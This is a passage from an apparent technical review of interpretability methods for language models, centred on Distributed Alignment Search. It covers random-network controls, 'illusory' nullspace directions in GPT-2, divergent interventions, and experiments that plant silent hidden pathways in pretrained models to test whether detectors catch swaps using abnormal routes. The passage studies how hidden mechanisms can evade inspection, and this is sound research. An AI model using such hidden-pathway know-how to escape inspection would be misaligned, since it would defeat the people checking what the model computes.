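With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a study can reach the usual threshold of 0.05 with a moderate amount of computation.

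Some apparent findings from probes do not pass the test. Probes trained on BERT's states to tell positive film reviews from negative ones did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes on 100 random versions of the same network. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. According to the paper, the other layers may still be informative, since much of the information is already in the vectors for individual words and survives a pass through random layers.

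Comparing a trained network with a random one can thus understate what the trained one has learned. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe on ELMo's second layer identified parts of speech with 96.6% accuracy, while a probe on an untrained network with ELMo's word vectors reached 96.3%. Although the accuracies were nearly equal, selectivity was 31.4 for ELMo and 20.6 for the untrained network, so the probe on ELMo relied much less on recognising individual words.

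*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* runs its own experiments on probes, while the evidence on DAS comes mainly from the people who developed DAS. Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on random networks, using a task that compares two pairs of objects. The four objects were represented by 16 numbers in total, and the networks answered at chance. DAS could not raise IIA in small networks, but IIA rose as the hidden layer grew to many times the size of the input. Their paper shows the values only in a graph. *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search*, a later blog post, gives an IIA of 64% for a hidden layer 256 times the size of the input, which would be 4,096 neurons.

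DAS reached 64% on a question with two answers, which is well above chance, in a network that can't answer the question at all. Geiger and colleagues are therefore too generous to the method when they take this result as a check that DAS "cannot construct entirely new behaviors from random structure". They explain that a very wide layer contains so many random mechanisms that a search can find useful ones. The result barely weakens their main finding on this task, because the trained networks had only 16 or 32 neurons per layer, and DAS can find almost nothing useful in random structure that small. It matters more for language models, whose states have thousands of entries.

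Wu and colleagues ran the corresponding test on a model with Alpaca's size and design but random weights, which got almost none of the price questions right. They trained Boundless DAS at its first layer. IIA ranged from 0% to 69% depending on the token, while always giving the most frequent answer would score 66%. At the tokens where IIA was near 66%, DAS had found directions that made the model output "yes" or "no", which it would not otherwise do, but they did not distinguish the cases that called for each answer. DAS could also shift the probability to the unrelated words "dog" and "give".

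Later papers overstate this result. Arora and colleagues cite it as a "substantial causal effect even on a randomly-initialised model", and Rozner and Shain repeat the phrase. DAS did substantially change which words the network produced, but 69% compared with 66% is hardly evidence that it had taught a random network to compare prices. CausalGym provides further evidence. It applied DAS to a billion-parameter model at successive stages of training, and on the two grammatical tasks it followed, DAS had an effect even before training began.

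Wu and colleagues reply that robustness checks answer this objection. The alignment they found in the random model had an IIA of 0% on every transfer test that the Alpaca alignment passed, so those tests can detect an accidental alignment. It also had an IIA of 0% when they moved it to a second random model, but this is less informative, because directions learned on one trained network would probably fail on another too. Wu and colleagues expect very large models to be more prone to such accidental structure.

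Rozner and Shain propose to avoid this problem by not training towards a hypothesis. Their method, perturbation, briefly fine-tunes a model on one altered example, such as "tall" in a sentence that calls for "taller", and measures which other examples change with it. In RoBERTa-large, a trained language model, the changes separated the "-er" of "taller" from the "-er" of "teacher" with a score of 0.889, where 0.5 is chance. In an untrained copy, the score was 0.518. So perturbation passes the test that DAS does not always pass. But it doesn't keep the model frozen, and it doesn't identify a subspace that carries the distinction, which DAS users want to find.

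### The BERT checks

The best defense of DAS is the 2026 blog post just mentioned, which describes one author's experiments with BERT on the MoNLI entailment task. Geiger and colleagues had not tried a random network on this task, although DAS could search a third of BERT's state for each variable. The author first repeated their experiment at layer 9 with 256 dimensions per variable. Three runs gave IIAs of 87.2%, 89.2% and 95.2%, and the post uses the best as its baseline.

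The first check replaced all of BERT's weights with random ones, and DAS reached 36.0% with 64 dimensions, 38.5% with 128 and 39.3% with 256. The second check randomised the trained network step by step from the top down, starting with the classifier that produces the answer. The third left the network intact and gave DAS meaningless targets. Shuffling the predicted answers among the training pairs lowered IIA to 50.7%, and building the pairs from random binary variables lowered it to 50.3%. The author concludes that DAS needs learned structure and cannot fit an arbitrary mapping.

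These large differences count in favour of DAS. If the freedom of the search were enough by itself to produce a high score, the random network should have scored much higher. The training loss ended at 680 for shuffled answers and 77 for the correct ones, so the rotation did not memorise the 24,000 pairs in five passes through the data, despite having several free parameters for each pair.

The post describes the random network's scores of 36% to 39% as below chance, but a network that ignores the swap and always gives the same answer should be right about half the time. The post probably scored IIA as it scored the task, with the F1 measure averaged over the two answers. If the labels are balanced, a network that always gives one answer gets an F1 of 66.7% for that answer and 0% for the other, which averages to 33.3%, exactly the task score that the post gives for its randomised networks.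 If the post did score IIA this way, the swaps hardly ever changed the random network's answer.

A network that hardly reacts to any swap is a poor test of whether DAS can learn a task. Its later layers may not respond to differences between states, or the states may be too similar for a swap to change much. In either case, DAS would fail regardless of its capacity. The wide random networks of Geiger and colleagues were different because the input vectors fed directly into the hidden layers and the states could vary a great deal. The post argues that BERT is a more favourable case for DAS than those networks, but it compares two different ratios, hidden layer size to input size in one case and hidden layer size to swapped subspace size in the other.

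The step-by-step check helps to separate the possible causes.

| Parts of BERT with random weights | Task score (F1) | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 95.2% |
| Classifier | 76.0% | 94.7% |
| Classifier and layer 11 | 33.3% | 68.2% |
| Classifier and layers 10 and 11 | 33.3% | 69.9% |
| Classifier and layers 9 to 11 | 33.3% | 55.1% |
| Everything | 33.3% | 33.9% |

IIA is 69.9% when BERT is intact up to the site of the swap and random above it (fourth row), but 33.9% when BERT is random throughout (last row). The layers above the site are equally random in both cases, so random upper layers can respond to a swap if the states below contain learned distinctions. This supports the author's claim that DAS depends on what the network has learned, and suggests that the fully random network failed mainly because of its states.

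The same row also counts against DAS. At a task score of 33.3%, the network can no longer do the task and, by the reasoning above, gives the same answer to every sentence pair. Yet a trained swap produces the answers predicted by the algorithm about 70% of the time. If the author retrained the rotation for each row, as in the fully random test, then DAS found directions that happen to work with the new random layers. The second row suggests the same problem. With a random classifier, the network's task score falls to 76.0%, but IIA remains at 94.7%. The author concludes that the causal structure lies in the representations and not in the final readout. But the trained swap has also made up for a broken readout, so its score no longer measures what the network does with those representations. Training also supplied a missing link to the output in the "dog" and "give" control.

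The check with shuffled labels has a different weakness. Shuffling the answers pair by pair leaves no rule that carries over to other pairs, so even a powerful learner should score about 50% on new ones. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shows this with ordinary probes. Probes for parity (whether a count is odd or even) were almost perfect with the real labels but scored between 49.8% and 50.2% when labels were shuffled across sequences. Hewitt and Liang had already shown that probes can learn arbitrary labels when the labels are consistent, so these low scores are not evidence that they can't.

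Hewitt and Liang distinguished labels that are random for each *example*, which test whether a method can memorise noise, from labels that are random for each *word*, which test whether it can learn a task with a stable but meaningless pattern. The second test is closer to what a critic of DAS suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses both kinds of control for probes that predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. One control gives all states at the same position a fixed random label, which a probe can learn by recognising the position. The other shuffles the real labels among the states at a position, to check that the probe can separate successes from failures there. Passing one control does not guarantee passing the other.

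The BERT checks include only labels that cannot be learned by finding a rule. They are also a single set of experiments with one reported value per condition. For the 256-dimensional subspace, the trained network is compared with only one random network, so the formula above could not give a p-value below 0.5.

An experimenter could easily add the missing control by giving every word in the MoNLI vocabulary an arbitrary bit, keeping it the same throughout training and testing, and training DAS to make BERT's answer depend on that bit. BERT is a good model to test because Geiger and colleagues found that the subspace for entailment at layer 9 contained the identities of the two words being compared, which is the information needed to look up an arbitrary bit. If DAS scored close to 95% on new sentence pairs, its success with real entailment would be weak evidence that BERT computes that relation.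 If it stayed near 50%, the critics would have to explain why DAS, if it can learn the task itself, learns only real entailment.

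## Whether a successful swap uses the network's normal pathway

A trained swap can use a distinction that the network really makes and still produce an answer from it through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how this can happen and reports examples in GPT-2.

A swap along a single direction changes the output only if the base and source states differ along it and the later layers respond to the difference. A direction that carries a concept meets both conditions by itself. But a direction can also be the sum of two unrelated ones, a *causally disconnected* direction that differs between the inputs but never affects the output, and a *dormant direction* that could affect the output but hardly varies on normal inputs. Swapping along either one alone does nothing, but swapping along their sum can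 change the answer.

### A toy network with a silent neuron

The toy network of Makelov and colleagues takes a number x and returns it unchanged. Its three hidden neurons, h₁, h₂ and h₃, have the values x, 0 and x, and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. So h₃ carries x to the output. h₁ also holds x, but the output doesn't depend on it. h₂ is always 0, although changing it would change the output.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). A swap that transfers x should raise the output from 1 to 5.

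| Part swapped | Patched state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the two neurons that do nothing separately. The component along it is 1/√2 for the base state and 5/√2 for the source state. Multiplying the difference, 4/√2, by the direction gives (2, 2, 0), which the swap adds to the base state, so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The same calculation works for any pair of inputs, so this direction would have an IIA of 100%. But h₃ keeps its base value, and the whole change in the output comes through a neuron that no input activates.

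Gradient descent can easily arrive at such a direction. By the gradient given earlier, each training step adds to d some of Δ, the difference between the two states, and some of g, the sensitivity of the loss to changes at the site. The loss doesn't require Δ and g to be related. Makelov and colleagues also prove that, if the dormant part never varies, the effect of a direction at an angle α to the disconnected part is proportional to cos α × sin α. The effect is therefore largest at 45 degrees, where the direction mixes the two parts equally.

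### Name order in GPT-2

The MLP block, a small feed-forward network in every transformer layer, is a likely place for this to happen. In GPT-2 Small, this block expands a vector of 768 entries into 3,072 hidden values, and a matrix W_out compresses them back to 768. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 hidden dimensions therefore can't affect the block's output. These form the *nullspace* of W_out, and the dimensions at right angles to them form its *rowspace*.

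Makelov and colleagues used sentences that name two people, such as Mary and John, and end with "John gave a book to". GPT-2 should complete them with "Mary", the name that is not repeated. Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model does this. Four attention heads (components that move information between token positions) in layers 7 and 8 write to the residual stream whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to select the other name. The layer 8 MLP lies between the two groups and contributes almost nothing.

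Makelov and colleagues trained DAS to find one direction for name order in the hidden values of that MLP block, and another in the residual stream after layer 8. The test sentences used names, objects, places and a sentence pattern absent from training. They mainly measured the logit difference, the logarithm of the odds between the correct name and the repeated one. If the swap reduces this difference by more than 100%, the repeated name becomes, on average, the more likely of the two.

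| Part swapped | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed to the repeated name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its rowspace part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its nullspace part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its rowspace part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its nullspace part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

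The learned MLP direction behaves like the one in the toy network. Removing its nullspace part cuts the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%, even though W_out maps that part to zero. Copying the whole MLP state makes the model slightly more confident in the correct name. The direction's two parts are about equal in length (0.65 and 0.75), as the 45-degree result predicts. The states separate by name order much more clearly along the nullspace part than along the rowspace part.

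A larger subspace has the same problem. With 100 dimensions, the reduction was 62%, but it fell to 17% when Makelov and colleagues split each direction into its two parts and swapped all the parts as separate directions.

In their most informative check, they trained DAS on an MLP block with random weights, then added the change the swap caused there to the real block's output. The effect was even larger than with the real block. The direction therefore doesn't depend on anything the block has learned. It requires only a block that receives the name order from the residual stream and can write back to that stream before the later heads use it.

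Makelov and colleagues accept the residual direction as faithful. It has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name-selecting heads are most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. On normal inputs, only the heads in layers 7 and 8 write name order along it. They also give a structural reason. Everything that earlier layers contribute at a token position passes through the residual stream, so no earlier component can send its signal around the swap, as the heads in layers 7 and 8 can with the MLP block. (The nullspace test is less strict here, because every direction in the stream can affect some later component. The test counts only three of the heads, which may be why the "nullspace" part still has an effect of 13.9%.)

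The paper recommends that other researchers run DAS on the residual stream and look for evidence beyond the final output. Its own tests were removing the nullspace part of the direction, patching the whole component, comparing how much activations vary along each part on normal inputs, and identifying which components write to the direction.

### Facts and edits

The same pattern appeared with facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching along a trained direction in an MLP block could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Removing the direction's nullspace part eliminated the effect, and patching the whole block had almost no effect.

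Makelov and colleagues connect this result to ROME, a method that edits a fact by adding a rank-one matrix to W_out. In layers 20 to 35, an intervention along a single direction closely reproduced ROME's edits. Without the nullspace part, the intervention changed the probability of the new answer by less than a thousandth of the possible increase. An edit can open a new route through a layer instead of changing a fact stored there, which could explain why other researchers had managed to edit facts in layers that did not seem to store them.

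Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in any MLP block between two components that communicate through the residual stream. They expect this because the block's hidden values are computed from the stream and so carry the distinction too, and because W_out can write in nearly any direction. They give theoretical and empirical support for both claims, but their examples of trained swaps come from two tasks.

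### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, agree that such directions are common in MLP blocks but reject the word "illusion". They mainly object that explanations everyone would accept can fail the same test.

They begin by writing the learned direction as d = n + r, where n is the nullspace part and r the rowspace part. A swap then changes the output of the MLP block by

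(Δ·n + Δ·r) W_out r

The swap changes the output only in the direction W_out r, but the size of the change also depends on how the states differ along n. Under the test, a direction counts as illusory if swapping along r alone has a much smaller effect than swapping along the full direction.

Wu and colleagues apply this test to h₃, the neuron that carries x in the toy network. Lowering h₂ by 1 and raising h₃ by 2 leaves the output 2h₂ + h₃ unchanged, so (0, −1, 2) is also in the nullspace. The direction of h₃ therefore splits into a nullspace part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a rowspace part (0, 0.4, 0.2). With the rowspace part alone, the swap from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so it keeps only 20% of the effect. By this test, the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider obviously genuine would count as an illusion.

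A network's inputs produce only some of the possible states, which in this example are the multiples of (1, 0, 1). A direction that follows how these states vary will usually lie partly in the nullspace of the later weights, because nothing prevents the states from having a component there. Wu and colleagues call this "a simple fact about the geometry of representations" and think an interpretability method should be able to discover such structure.

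The toy calculation is less damaging than it looks, because the value of 1.8 depends on the length of the rowspace part. That length is only 0.45, and a short vector weakens a swap both when measuring the difference and when writing it back. Makelov and colleagues rescale the part to length one and swap along that direction. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling makes the problem worse, but in this network it has the opposite effect. A swap along (0, 2, 1)/√5 produces the state (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of exactly 5, so h₃ passes.

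The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes the test. In a network with a single output, the rowspace part of every direction lies on the same line, so the test can't distinguish the two explanations. Makelov and colleagues concede that their toy distinction is artificial. In suitably rotated coordinates, (1, 1, 0)/√2 becomes the direction that carries x, and the other two coordinates form a disconnected and dormant pair. The MLP block in GPT-2 has 768 outputs, so the test can distinguish them there, and rescaling did not prevent the fall from 46.7% to 13.5%.

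### Training and evaluation

Wu and colleagues also argue that the examples from real models reflect how Makelov and colleagues trained and scored their interventions. In the MLP block of GPT-2, the swap changed the answer in only 4.2% of cases, although the model was right in 91.6%. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. In their own studies, such as the one on Alpaca, the rate is routinely much higher.

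They consider the logit difference misleading because it can fall by half without any change in behaviour. If the probability of the correct name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%, but the model gives the same answer with almost the same confidence. The warning is fair, but the example is far from this case. GPT-2 initially favoured the correct name by about 33 to 1, so reducing the logit difference by 46.7% lowers the odds to about 6.5 to 1.

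Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components usually contribute to one answer, so a real contribution from one of them may not be enough to change it. Wu and colleagues' reply contains evidence for this. When they trained DAS on single attention heads in layer 8, IIA was 0% for each. But when they trained it on all the heads except one, IIA dropped most when the missing head was head 6 or head 10. An IIA near zero therefore doesn't show that a component is irrelevant, and the 4.2% doesn't show whether the MLP direction matters.

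The reply's criticism of the factual experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction only had to make the model return one particular answer. This tests a trivial hypothesis, and the direction would probably fail on other facts. This objection doesn't apply to the name experiment, where the test sentences were new.

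Wu and colleagues also object that one of the supporting checks infers a cause from how normal inputs spread out along a direction, a weakness it shares with probes. This objection weakens that check, but it doesn't apply to the comparison of swaps with and without the nullspace part, because that comparison is itself an intervention.

### What remains in dispute

The two groups agree on most of the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, IIA was 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP block. They also found that the signal comes mainly from that layer's attention heads. Neither group believes the MLP block normally supplies the name order.

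They disagree about how to describe a direction that changes the output when swapped alone but lies in a block that normally contributes nothing. In the toy network, swapping along (1, −1, 0)/√2 gives the state (3, −2, 1) and lowers the output from 1 to −3. Swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2 raises the output by 4, and swapping along both leaves it at 1. One could say the network has two real routes whose effects cancel. Wu and colleagues compare this to computing x − x + x, which copies x in two different ways.

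Makelov and colleagues admit they can't rule out this description for GPT-2, but they consider it unlikely because near-perfect cancellation between strong signals should be rare and would have to occur in almost every MLP block between two communicating components. Their result with random weights is more convincing. If a swap works at least as well in an untrained block, its success is poor evidence that the trained block represents name order.

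The reply does show that a large nullspace part doesn't by itself make an explanation false. The explanation's truth depends on whether the signal also takes that route on normal inputs, which the nullspace test measures only indirectly. The exchange also left open whether a well-trained swap could use an abnormal route and still reach a high IIA. The swap in the MLP block did not reach a high IIA.

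### Harmless and harmful departures from normal states

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, consider any intervention that creates states outside the normal range, which they call divergence. Christopher Potts co-wrote both this paper and the reply.

A simple example shows why divergence is hard to avoid. Suppose the normal states fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on its edge, but a swap that takes the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) produces (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the disc. With enough swaps, some points will land outside any shape except a box aligned with the coordinates. Grant and colleagues measured divergence in three common methods, including Boundless DAS, and in each case the patched states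 were further from normal states than normal states are from each other.

Divergence from natural activations is harmless if it doesn't change what the later layers compute. It might lie in their nullspace, or they might use only the sign of a coordinate. In the second case, replacing a 3 with a 1 could create a combination of values that never occurs naturally but has the same effect as the original.

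A swap is harmful ("pernicious" in the paper's terms) if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit or circuit that stays silent on normal inputs. In the paper's example, a unit computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and is active only if the result is positive. This never happens for normal states of class A or class B. One normal state of class B is (0, 0, 1, 0). To turn it into class A, an experimenter adds the difference between the average states of the two classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The patched state is (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which gives the normally silent unit a value of 0.5. The network now answers "A" only because of that unit, since both units that normally signal class A are off.

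Adding the same vector to a different class B state activates one of the normal class A units instead. The same intervention can therefore use the normal pathway for one input and a hidden one for another, and both count as successes.

A hidden pathway can also have effects that the test inputs don't reveal. In an extended version of the example, the patched network still answers "A" while a signal from the context is below 0.75, but switches to a third answer when the signal is higher. Without the patch, this switch could not happen until the signal reached 1. An experiment that only used signals below 0.75 would miss this side effect.

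A divergence can be harmful when researchers make a claim about the network's own mechanism, because that claim depends on which pathway the swap uses. The pathway doesn't matter if they want to show only that a subspace can control the output.

As a remedy, Grant and colleagues add a term to the training loss that keeps patched states close to normal ones. For example, if a swap should produce a state in which the left price check is true and the right one is false, they average real states with those values and penalise the patched state's distance from that average. In the price experiment on Alpaca, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering IIA. In a synthetic task, training with only the new term reduced divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA remained above 99%. The resulting alignments also transferred better to classes absent from training.

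The remedy reduces all divergence, whether harmful or harmless, and doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive. Grant and colleagues say they have no principled way to classify harmful divergence.

### Pathways planted on purpose

In an ordinary network, nobody knows which swaps succeed without using the normal pathway. Liu and Chen (2026) got around this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by adding hidden pathways to four pretrained models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. They used two tasks. In the gender task, the model continues a sentence such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she", and in the agreement task it chooses between a singular and a plural verb.

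Each planted unit watches one direction u in the input x to an MLP block above the site of the swap. Its activity is

a = max(0, u·x − b)

where b is slightly higher than the largest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore silent on all of these prompts and leaves the model's answers unchanged. If an intervention pushes the state past the threshold, the unit fires and may shift the answer. Each configuration had 24 such units. For half of them, an intervention could reach the threshold by pushing too far along the directions in which normal states vary most, and the others required more unusual states.

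Liu and Chen built four kinds of pathway:

- Silent pathways consist of new units that affect the answer directly.
- Hijacked pathways drive one existing neuron.
- Distributed pathways spread the signal over 64 existing neurons.
- In-range pathways spread it over 128 neurons but keep each one within its normal range, so that only their combination is unusual.

The experimenters can switch off the planted units, so they know how much each successful swap depends on them. They call a success pathway-dominated if the units supply more than half of the margin between the two answers. Such a swap may still succeed without the units.

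Liu and Chen trained DAS with one dimension on the modified models and ran it on new pairs. The figures in the table are percentages and cover the silent, hijacked and distributed pathways, except in the last column.

| Model | Successful swaps, gender | Pathway-dominated share, gender | Pathway-dominated share, agreement | In-range share, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 87–91 | 90–95 | 0.2–7 | 17 |
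| Pythia-1.4B | 70–78 | 81–91 | 17–26 | 16 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 70–85 | 86–97 | 46–47 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33–39 | 95–100 | 47–76 | 25 |

On the gender task, 81% to 100% of the successes depended mainly on the planted pathways. Most swaps succeeded in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, so this result counters the objection that abnormal routes appear only when IIA is very low. The swaps also acted on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS. Intervening there prevents a signal from bypassing the swap, but the layers above can still respond abnormally to the patched state.

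The lower shares for agreement suggest that DAS is less likely to use a shortcut when the normal signal is strong. The strength of the shortcut also matters, and the experimenters chose it. They calibrated the units so that exceeding the threshold by one standard deviation of normal variation typically shifted the logit difference by about 3, which multiplies the odds by about 20. The results show what the search tends to find when a convenient shortcut exists, but they don't measure how often natural models contain one.

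### Searching where the normal signal is absent

Liu and Chen also tested whether DAS would succeed without the normal signal. They first trained DAS on the unmodified model. They then trained it again on the modified model, excluding from the search the direction found in the first run and the 32 directions along which the states at the site vary most.

On the gender task, with the same three kinds of pathway, restricted DAS still succeeded on 12% to 26% of examples in GPT-2, 14% to 20% in the Pythia models and 8% to 10% in Qwen. Planted pathways dominated in all of the GPT-2 successes, 76% to 98% of the Pythia successes and nearly all of the Qwen successes, though only about a quarter of the Qwen configurations produced any success.

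The restriction doesn't always remove the normal signal. On agreement in the Pythia models, restricted DAS succeeded in 16% to 24% of cases, but the planted pathways dominated only 20% to 51% of those successes. Information about grammatical number probably extends beyond the excluded directions. Success in the restricted space is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't by itself prove that the swap used an abnormal route.

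### How well the wrong route can be detected

One way to detect a swap that succeeds through the wrong pathway is to measure how far the patched state lies from normal states. Liu and Chen score such detectors by the probability that they rate a success through a planted pathway as more suspicious than a genuine success, so guessing gives 0.5. Two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the gender task and never above 0.62 on either task. Successes through planted pathways were often closer to normal states than genuine successes were, perhaps because a small change to the state was enough to trigger the planted pathway.

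Their own detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, looks at the layers above the swap. It records the range of each neuron's activity on normal inputs with the same answer, then repeats the patched run with every neuron held within its range. The score is

HPC = (margin lost by holding neurons in range) / (typical margin on normal inputs)

A score of 0 means the answer didn't depend on abnormal activity in single neurons, and a score of 1 means the answer lost as much as a typical normal margin.

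For silent, hijacked and distributed pathways, this detector scored 0.82 to 1.00 in all four models. Liu and Chen acknowledge that these are easy cases, because the pathways produce the kind of activity that the detector removes. For in-range pathways, it scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. A variant that first moves each layer's activity towards nearby normal patterns did better, scoring 0.73 to 0.85 on the Pythia models and on agreement in Qwen. On gender, the variant scored close to chance for GPT-2 (0.57) and Qwen (0.48).

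A related penalty can steer training away from the planted pathways. Grant and colleagues keep the patched state close to normal, while Liu and Chen penalise unusual activity in the MLP blocks above it. On the gender task in GPT-2, Liu and Chen's penalty cut the share of DAS successes dominated by planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5% for the three easier kinds of pathway. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%, so the network's own mechanism could produce nearly as many successes. With restricted DAS, however, the planted pathways still dominated 92–100% of the remaining successes. Liu and Chen tested the penalty only on GPT-2.

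### Unmodified models

The detector can also test for hidden pathways that nobody planted. In the four unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions, including ordinary DAS, had an HPC score above 1. In Pythia-6.9B, restricted DAS succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples when Liu and Chen excluded only the direction of greatest variation and the one that ordinary DAS had found, but none of the 2,232 successes scored above 1.

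This result is favorable to DAS, but only for pathways that the detector can identify. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of the successful swaps that used the wrong pathway when the pathway was one of the three easier kinds, but at most 2.6% when it was in-range. The detector also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss a pathway through attention heads or other positions.

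Qwen was the exception. With the same two directions excluded, 49 of 154 successful swaps on agreement and 10 of 71 on gender scored above 1. In all of them, the swap was at the last token and drove neurons that are active on normal inputs outside their usual range. Liu and Chen treat these as only candidates, because nobody can switch off a natural pathway to check, and later layers may react to the clamping in ways that inflate the score.

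## Whether a high score shows where a concept is represented

If a trained swap can succeed through an abnormal pathway, its success at a site is also uncertain evidence about location. Researchers still tend to report locations, typically by training a swap at many sites and naming the one where it worked best. "The model represents negation at this word, in this layer" can mean four different things:

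- The information is present at the site. A probe can show this if it does much better on the real property than on a control task.
- A swap at the site can change the output. A high IIA on new pairs shows this directly.
- The network's own computation passes through the site. This takes an intervention at that site that transfers what the network computed there, without a part chosen for its effect on the answer.
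- This subspace carries this concept and no other. A swap must change the outputs that depend on the concept and leave others alone, for all the inputs that the claim covers.

A probe can read information from a model's state without providing a way to control the model's answer. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, linear probes read the carry entering a column of an addition from the last token of the prompt. They were right 71% of the time in one model and 74% in the other, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. But pushing the state along the probe's direction, to the average value for the opposite carry, made the matching answer no more likely than equally large pushes in random directions did.

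The opposite gap matters more for DAS. A swap can control the output from a site through which the network itself sends almost nothing.

### Comparing a learned swap with the whole state, site by site

Tanyel and Ayvaz mapped 78 tasks in six models with 124 million to one billion parameters. Each map has a site for every region of the sentence, such as the subject, at every second layer. At each site they compared one-dimensional DAS with whole-state patching. They measured effects as fractions of the *full effect*, which is the change in the log odds between two answers when the source input replaces the entire base input.

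DAS moved the output significantly further than whole-state patching at 90% of the sites that a difference between the inputs could reach (16,489 of 18,221). The median margin at those sites was 0.14 of the full effect. The share of such sites was 94% to 97% on grammatical tasks and 53% to 81% on tasks about facts, names and sentiment. Patching part of a state can move the output further than patching all of it when the rest of the state pushes the output the other way, and the usual loss rewards DAS for finding such a part. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters gave a similar result on three tasks, with DAS ahead at 1,322 of 1,352 sites.

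Whole-state patching can itself miss a contribution. Suppose the model calls a review negative only if the adjective and the verb are both negative. Patching either word alone would then do nothing, although the network uses both. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore also patch each site together with one other region of the same layer and calculate what the site adds:

added effect = effect of patching both − effect of patching the other region alone

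They use the training pairs to choose between patching the site alone and pairing it with another region, then measure the effect on test pairs. This is whole-state patching in the site's best context. Their *route test* compares it with the learned swap:

1. If whole-state patching has an effect clearly above zero, the site is on the network's route for these inputs. The ratio of the two effects shows how far DAS exceeds what the network sends through it.
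2. If whole-state patching has no such effect but DAS does, and the difference between them is significant, the site is *off-route*.
3. If neither holds, there is no evidence that the network uses the site.

The 4,300 off-route sites made up nearly a quarter of the total. Most of the DAS effects there were small, with a median of 0.04 of the full effect and nine in ten below 0.43. A map that shades each site by its effect would show most of them only faintly, but a paper that counts every significant effect as a location would include them all.

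One could object that an off-route site may carry the concept along with something that cancels it. Tanyel and Ayvaz reply that the output receives only the net effect, which is close to zero. This describes the site's effect on the output, but it doesn't show that the concept is absent from the site or that later layers ignore it. The dispute over the x − x + x network was about the same distinction.

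The reference can also miss a contribution that needs three regions or depends on earlier tokens, because it adds at most one other region and patches only the last token of each. Whole-state patching can create artificial mixtures too. In Pythia-410m, patching the adjective and the verb of a review in one of the middle layers produced about 122% of the full effect, so the mixed run went further than the source run. Whole-state patching is still better evidence about the route than a trained swap, because nobody selected its contents for their effect.

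### A film review and the role of attention

One of the maps uses Qwen2.5-0.5B with the prompt "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". The two inputs in a pair differ only in the adjective and the verb, and the measured answer is "terrible" as opposed to "great". The table gives effects as fractions of the full effect.

| Word and layer | DAS | Whole state, best context | DAS with attention frozen |
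|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | about 0 | 0.006 |

At "sweet", DAS scores no higher than intervening on the whole state, but at "cherished" in layer 10 it scores 0.86, compared with only about 0.1 for the whole state. Someone who saw only the DAS column would conclude that the verb in layer 10 matters more than the adjective in layer 2, when in fact the adjective matters more.

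The last column helps explain the difference. Attention weights set how much each position takes from every other, and *freezing* attention holds them at their values from the base run, from the site's layer upwards. A swap can then still change what the site passes on, but not how much of it other positions take. Freezing removes almost all of DAS's lead over whole-state patching at "cherished". When the source review is negative, the learned direction makes a head in a later layer attend much more from the last word to the verb, but when the source is positive, it lowers that attention and moves the answer by only 0.03. The average of 0.86 therefore comes almost entirely from swaps with a negative source.

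Tanyel and Ayvaz give a formula for how a partial swap can attract attention that the whole state does not. Let a be the direction in the state that raises a head's attention score for the site, and Δ the difference between the source and base states. To a first approximation, the score changes by

whole state: a·Δ

one direction d: (a·d)(d·Δ), which is at most (a·Δ + |a||Δ|)/2

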